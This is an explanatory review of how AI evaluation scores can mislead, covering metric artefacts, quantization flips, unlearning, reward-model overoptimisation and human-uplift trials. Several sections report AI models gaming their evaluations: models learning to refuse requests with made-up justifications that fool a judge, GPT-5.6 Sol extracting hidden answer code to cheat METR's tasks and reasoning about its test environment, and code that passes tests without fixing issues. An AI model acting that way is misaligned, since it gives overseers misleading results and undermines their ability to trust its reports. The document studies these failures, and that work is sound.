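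The arithmetic experiment is strong evidence that a metric alone can produce a jump, because the outputs stayed fixed while the scoring changed. The smooth curve isn't necessarily the better measure, though. A bookkeeper has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five, so the exact-match score is closer to what she cares about. The finer measure is more useful to someone forecasting what the next model will do. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

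### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 tests with each model's training loss instead of its size. On eight tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, models of every size stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four tests were GSM8K, its Chinese translation, and two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese.

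For MMLU and C-Eval, they also plotted the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which has no threshold. The turning point was still there. They also tried the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. It improved more clearly after the turning point, but it had already been improving before then.

The early improvement in the Brier score doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning. On questions with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model knows any answers, so a continuous metric can also change when the model's knowledge hasn't.

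A jump can also depend on luck in training. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they don't see how much the results vary between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely couldn't. The share in the successful group grew gradually with size, so the average score rose fairly smoothly. But a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump when the next network happened to fall in the successful group. The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues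 replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, some stayed near 0% while others reached 25% or more, and above 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. Much of this jump came from learning the answer format, because random guessing would score about 25% and the copies near 0% hadn't learned to reply with one of the four letters. The researchers used small or partly reset models because training dozens of large ones from scratch costs too much, so the largest models may not vary as widely.

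Averages can hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into losses on groups of similar examples. The loss on some groups fell abruptly during training while the overall curve stayed smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary.

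*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Before anyone claims that an ability has emerged, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checks such as using a continuous score, varying the prompts, grouping tasks by difficulty, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

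### Step accuracy and task length

Exact match hides progress in weak models. A test of short, easy steps hides it in strong ones, because they are already close to 100%. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

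H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

A model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 0.999 has the same chance at about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher. If the test had 200 questions, the first model would make two mistakes on average and the second 0.2, a difference that chance could easily hide. A user who needs the task to succeed 80% of the time could rely on the first model for about 22 steps and the second for about 223.

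*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. For task length to keep doubling from one step to 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or remember anything from training. Five of the seven models in the main test were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B,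 had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, partly because the models had more text to process. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors these answers contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long conversations well when the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when those answers contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect.

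Errors are therefore not independent in the models that answer immediately. But self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it can't shorten a run that ends at the first one. It matters more in work where a mistake is tolerable and the model continues.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues had the models add up many numbers in one turn and looked for the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. If the formula held, GPT-5's accuracy would be 99.99% per step and Gemini's 99.81%, and both would round to 100% on a test of single steps.

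These results come from one artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The formula can also underestimate how many steps a model can complete, because a coding model that runs its program can detect and fix errors. If a model with a step accuracy of 99% repaired half of its errors in time, it would manage about 138 steps instead of 69. So a buyer can't work out from single-step accuracy how long a task a model will complete, and has to test it on tasks of the length they need.

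### Answers that change while accuracy does not

A score can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel. Developers often reduce the memory a model needs by *quantization*, which stores its numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. They usually check the quantized model by testing its accuracy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization methods on seven tests, mostly using Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy changed by 2% or less, but up to 13.6% of the answers *flipped*, meaning they went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which used 8 bits, left nearly all the answers unchanged.

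Compression changes some answers from wrong to right, which partly offsets the changes from right to wrong in the model's score. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, so an answer is most likely to change when the margin is small. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore less stable, which helps explain the balance even though there are more ways to be wrong than right.

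Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and compression changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The model loses 30 right answers. Of the 60 wrong answers that change, a third would become right if the new answers were random, but the proportion is usually higher because the options aren't equally likely. If half become right, the model gains 30 right answers. Its accuracy is still 60%, although 60 answers have switched between right and wrong.

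*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a compressed model could differ from the original in which questions it gets right, even if their accuracy is equal. If both have an accuracy of 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20% to 60%. It is 20% in the extreme case where the compressed model gets right every question that the original got wrong. If 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong, equally in both directions, the share would be 53.2%.

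Later experiments have found flips in other kinds of model. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies models that act as judges and choose the better of two answers. Compressing one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions. Of these changes, 94 went in one direction and 96 in the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.07 points. Developers who use such a judge as an automatic grader could replace it with the compressed version, see nearly the same accuracy, and still get different verdicts on particular answers.

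Most of the judges' flips were on close decisions. If compression adds a random error with standard deviation σ to the gap between a judge's scores for the two answers, the decision flips when the error is large enough to reverse the gap. For normally distributed errors, the chance of this is about 16% when the gap equals σ and 2% when it is 2σ. In a set of judges that give each answer a numerical score, at least 95.7% of flips occurred where the gap was less than 2σ, though flips were rarer overall than this calculation predicts.

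Counting flips can also miss a change. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and compressed it to 4 bits. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, and accuracy hardly changed. But the scores underlying the answers shifted towards those the model gave when the researchers replaced the image with an average one, which suggests that the compressed model relied less on the image.

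Some answers would have changed without any compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures how many decisions flip after someone restarts the server, changes the number of requests it handles together, or switches software. It also cites a study by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which changing the software alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. These factors are influence quantities, and a developer who doesn't measure their effect may blame compression for flips that come from the server.

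### How far one model is from another

Dutta and colleagues recommend that developers report a *distance metric*, which measures how far the compressed model has moved from the original, alongside accuracy. The number of flips is one such metric. Another is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. If the original gives token v the probability p(v) and the compressed model gives it q(v), then

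KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v)),

averaged over all positions in the text. It is zero when the models agree completely. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the number of flips was 0.981.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) finds that a simpler distance, *total variation*, is easier to interpret. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the invented example below, compression moves 0.10 of probability from the first token to the second in each of two sentences.

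| | Original model | Compressed model | KL | Total variation | First choice changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Sentence 2 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.10 | No |

KL is almost twice as large in the second sentence, where the model's choice stays the same. Total variation doesn't show which choices will change either, but over many tokens it gives a good estimate of how many do. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of tokens on which the model's first choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

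When a disturbance is small, doubling it roughly doubles the number of changed choices but quadruples KL divergence, so the number of changed choices grows with the square root of KL. The factor for converting between the two also varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose results were reported on different original models and texts. When the flip rates in a pair differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL put them in the wrong order in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. Total variation was less closely related to flip rate for two newer models on computer code.

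These measures show how many choices change, but users may care more about whether the new choices are worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write this as an identity. If two models disagree on D of N tasks, meaning that only one of them succeeds, and the compressed model wins a fraction f of those disagreements, then

compressed score = original score + D × (2f − 1)/N.

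Suppose the original model solves 300 of 500 tasks and the compressed model disagrees with it on 40, meaning that only one of them solves each. If the compressed model solves 20 of those 40, both models score 60%. If it solves only 12, the number of disagreements is the same, but its score falls to 56.8%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 41 of another, Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, higher KL divergence went with worse benchmark results (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. KL divergence still tracked how often the models disagreed, but it helped little in choosing between two good versions.

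The researchers chose the cutoff for "close" partly because the correlation below it was not significant, so the absence of a correlation is less surprising than it sounds. They also repeated the analysis with a separate definition, based on keeping at least 99% of the original's score. Random error in the benchmark scores could also hide a real correlation among versions this similar. All four researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, which made some of the compressed models in the comparison.

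Whether flips count as damage therefore depends on what the compressed model is for. Dutta and colleagues argue that it should be a drop-in replacement, so any change is a defect. That is right for a firm that has checked the original model's answers and relies on getting the same ones. Someone who only wants good answers can ignore a flip that is as likely to help as to hurt, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show whether the model's written replies are still good. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips wrote significantly worse replies, a decline that users might notice. GPT-4 scored the replies, so this finding also depends on an automatic grader.

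### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous information, a process called *unlearning*, and then test it with questions about that information. If its score drops to the level expected from guessing, the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer use it when asked. In the second case, the drop is a spurious change because the information is still there, and the test doesn't show what the model could do after further training.

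In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They applied unlearning to sets of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years in which various events happened. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model could answer the remaining questions, it must have kept those facts despite the unlearning, because the retraining didn't reveal them.

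They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and gave the original model the same retraining for comparison. For example, if the original then answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly and the unlearned model 53%, the recovery rate would be 53/60, or 88%. The actual rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning left the model's other abilities mostly intact, so most of the information had survived.

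Facts that the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning, such as the birthdays of invented people, seemed harder to recover. Developers who test an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes what a model learned in its original training.

The 88% applies to methods from 2024 and mainly to one fairly small model, and newer methods may do better. Retraining also gives firmer evidence that a method failed than that it worked. Any facts that return were still in the model, but the method may not have removed the rest, because a different kind of retraining might still bring them back.

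## Laboratory comparisons: the score rises and the quality does not

When developers train a model to get a higher score, the score usually goes up. To find out whether the model's answers have also improved, they need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as a larger model's ratings, a set of known correct answers, or an expert's review.

### Optimising against a reward model

No program can reliably test whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, further training can make the answers worse in people's judgment while the reward model's score keeps rising, an effect called *overoptimisation*. Measuring it is expensive because people have to judge new answers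 at every stage of training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

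They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to the same question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Either way, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. They defined a distance d as the square root of K and found that two formulas fitted the results:

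best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

The gold score here is the gain over the original model, in standard deviations. α describes how fast optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how fast the benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2 with a gain of one standard deviation, which corresponds to picking from about 147 answers. With more answers than that, the one with the highest proxy score is worse on average. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain has fallen to zero, although the proxy score has kept rising.

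Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the gold score well for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so it took more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same K, although a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner.

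If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly but would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

### What a synthetic gold standard misses

The gold model is also a proxy for what people want. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model that shares this weakness would score such an answer highly, so the curves leave out this kind of overoptimisation. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have made similar mistakes, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. The experiment shows that overoptimisation can follow a regular curve,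 but developers can't use its results to work out where quality would peak for real users.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the gain depends on the amount of comparison data. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM))),

where M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data helps, but slowly. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this type explained 97–99% of the variation in results. The gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

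Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd × ln k to the gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd and the third only 0.41βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

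Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because the best answer still gets the highest score. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

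*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early decline in a legal-reasoning model, measured against real labels instead of a gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. K had reached only about 0.007, so a small K does not guarantee safety. On a held-out set of 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

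### When the stronger judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on that model's scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and models trained against them showed the familiar pattern of a rising training reward and a falling gold score. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring received very high gold scores.

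When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse requests and give a made-up justification that persuaded the gold judge. The researchers had expected some manipulation and had already added a rule against it to the gold judge's instructions. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

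After training, both kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects on the models trained against them. Testing on the fixed set did little to predict this difference because such a set can't include the unusual answers that a model will discover only by optimising against a particular judge.

Judges often work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge can wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using one judge during training and a panel of three stronger models from different companies to check the results.

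The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was giving full credit when the answer contained only one of two things a criterion required.

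Using a stronger judge did not solve the rubric's problems. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so a long answer had many ways to gain points and few to lose them. This is a plausible explanation for the panel's reversal, though the researchers did not test it by changing the weights.

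The three panel members are all language models, so they may share preferences that people don't have. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another. This supports the panel's rubric scores more than its overall preferences.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the gap between a training judge and a stronger judge as a warning sign and argues that a fixed bias in either one can't widen the gap. This is true of a judge that always adds half a point, but a judge's error can also grow as a model learns to exploit it. If both judges make the same error, the gap may stay small while the answers get worse. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reading the answers revealed problems that the gold score had missed.

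Models do not exploit every flaw in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. The models began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A developer who stops checking after 50 steps might conclude that all eight judges were safe.

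### Code that passes its tests

Programmers' tests are harder to game than a language model's grading, but they check only part of what a project needs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had originally taken programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the programmers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged none ready to merge.

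Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The model had therefore done useful work, even though it scores zero if only mergeable changes are counted.

Four changes are too few for a reliable estimate. If half of all test-passing changes were ready to merge, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of finding none among four. METR's own staff reviewed the changes, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

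METR's later study of SWE-bench Verified addressed several of these weaknesses by having project maintainers review far more changes. But the human solutions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

In that study, the gap between test scores and acceptance was 34.9 points before METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, and 24 points afterwards. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject good code whether a model or a person wrote it. This is plausible because the review was blind, but METR couldn't check it.

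METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes were rated at least 80% of the way there. The models' success rates were still about half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness about finishing touches doesn't fully explain the gap.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code show changes between models that the test scores and acceptance rates do not show well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers accepted many more of its changes, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, but its acceptance rate was hardly higher than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of its failures were less serious, though, because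 the code worked and was only untidy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on just three more issues and improved mainly in code quality. Opus 4's progress would be useful to a firm whose programmers can tidy up code, but of little benefit to one that wants to merge changes without editing them.

### Research papers that the original authors rejected

Judging research is more complex than a maintainer's review of a small code change. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

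The agents did all the engineering that the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help limited to matters such as credentials and a bug in the agent software. Of the 11 project members who had answered a question about this beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents would have rated highly if judged by the number of experiments they completed.

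The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals. When these methods failed, it concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

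AI reviewers had flagged many of the same faults. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient with early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers' accuracy is unknown, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two.

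The human verdict also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Blind conference review would remove those biases but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Two papers are also a very small sample, although repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced similar failures. The researchers plan to test newer models.

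They found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents ran real experiments and reported disappointing findings, but the research was poor.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a score hard to interpret even when evaluators detect it. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

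The time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these figures shows how many of the four tasks the model could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's skill if it could have solved some of them, while counting it as success credits the model for programming when it may only have found a hole in the test. Discarding the attempts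 leaves less data, and it left METR with none on several of the most informative long tasks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The same test runs could therefore suggest either no progress over existing models or an enormous jump. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

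How often a model cheats can vary with the wording of a task or the instructions to the agent, so two evaluators may get different rates from the same model. Models can also recognise a test and may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR might become more concerned if it detects much less misbehaviour in a later model, because that model may have learned to avoid detection.

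## Randomised trials with people

In most of these laboratory comparisons, the model worked alone. People usually ask AI something, read the answer and decide what to do, and they can go wrong at each step. Researchers can test a person and a model together in a randomised trial, the method the CAST investigators used to test heart drugs. They choose at random who may use AI, then compare outcomes between the groups. They don't let people choose for themselves because those who chose AI might have done better or worse even without it.

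### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

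The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

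The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the AI users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%. The AI users did not differ significantly from the control group on this measure. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference is five to six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

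The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more later in only 7 of those. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

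Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine. But lack of knowledge can't explain most of the participants' failure to name conditions, because the models alone were right about 95% of the time. A newer model would help mainly by asking about missing symptoms or giving clearer advice. Better medical judgement could also help with choosing the course of action, which the models alone often got wrong.

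Doctors have also had trouble benefiting from AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays and another in which a language model only marginally helped physicians with diagnosis. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tried two ways of predicting such failures in the same models without recruiting 1,298 people. The first used 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models typically reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the corresponding scenario correctly.

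The second test replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied too little. Each combination of model and scenario was run ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never.

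The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated patients did 30 points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, real users did about 6 to 10 points better, depending on the model. In naming conditions, simulated patients' scores were unrelated to real users' scores. The researchers tested only one set of instructions for the simulated patient, over ten scenarios, so a different simulation might do better.

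Participants in the trial read about an illness they did not have and earned £2.25, so they may have behaved differently from real patients. Someone in pain knows their symptoms without reading about them and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened and in a hurry. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

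Governments and AI companies worry that a model could give people with little training the skills to make a biological weapon. Benchmarks seem to support this worry. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the quantity that matters here is closer to *uplift*, which is how much more people can do with AI than without it.

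Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and had them work on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 participants access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

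The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

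The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

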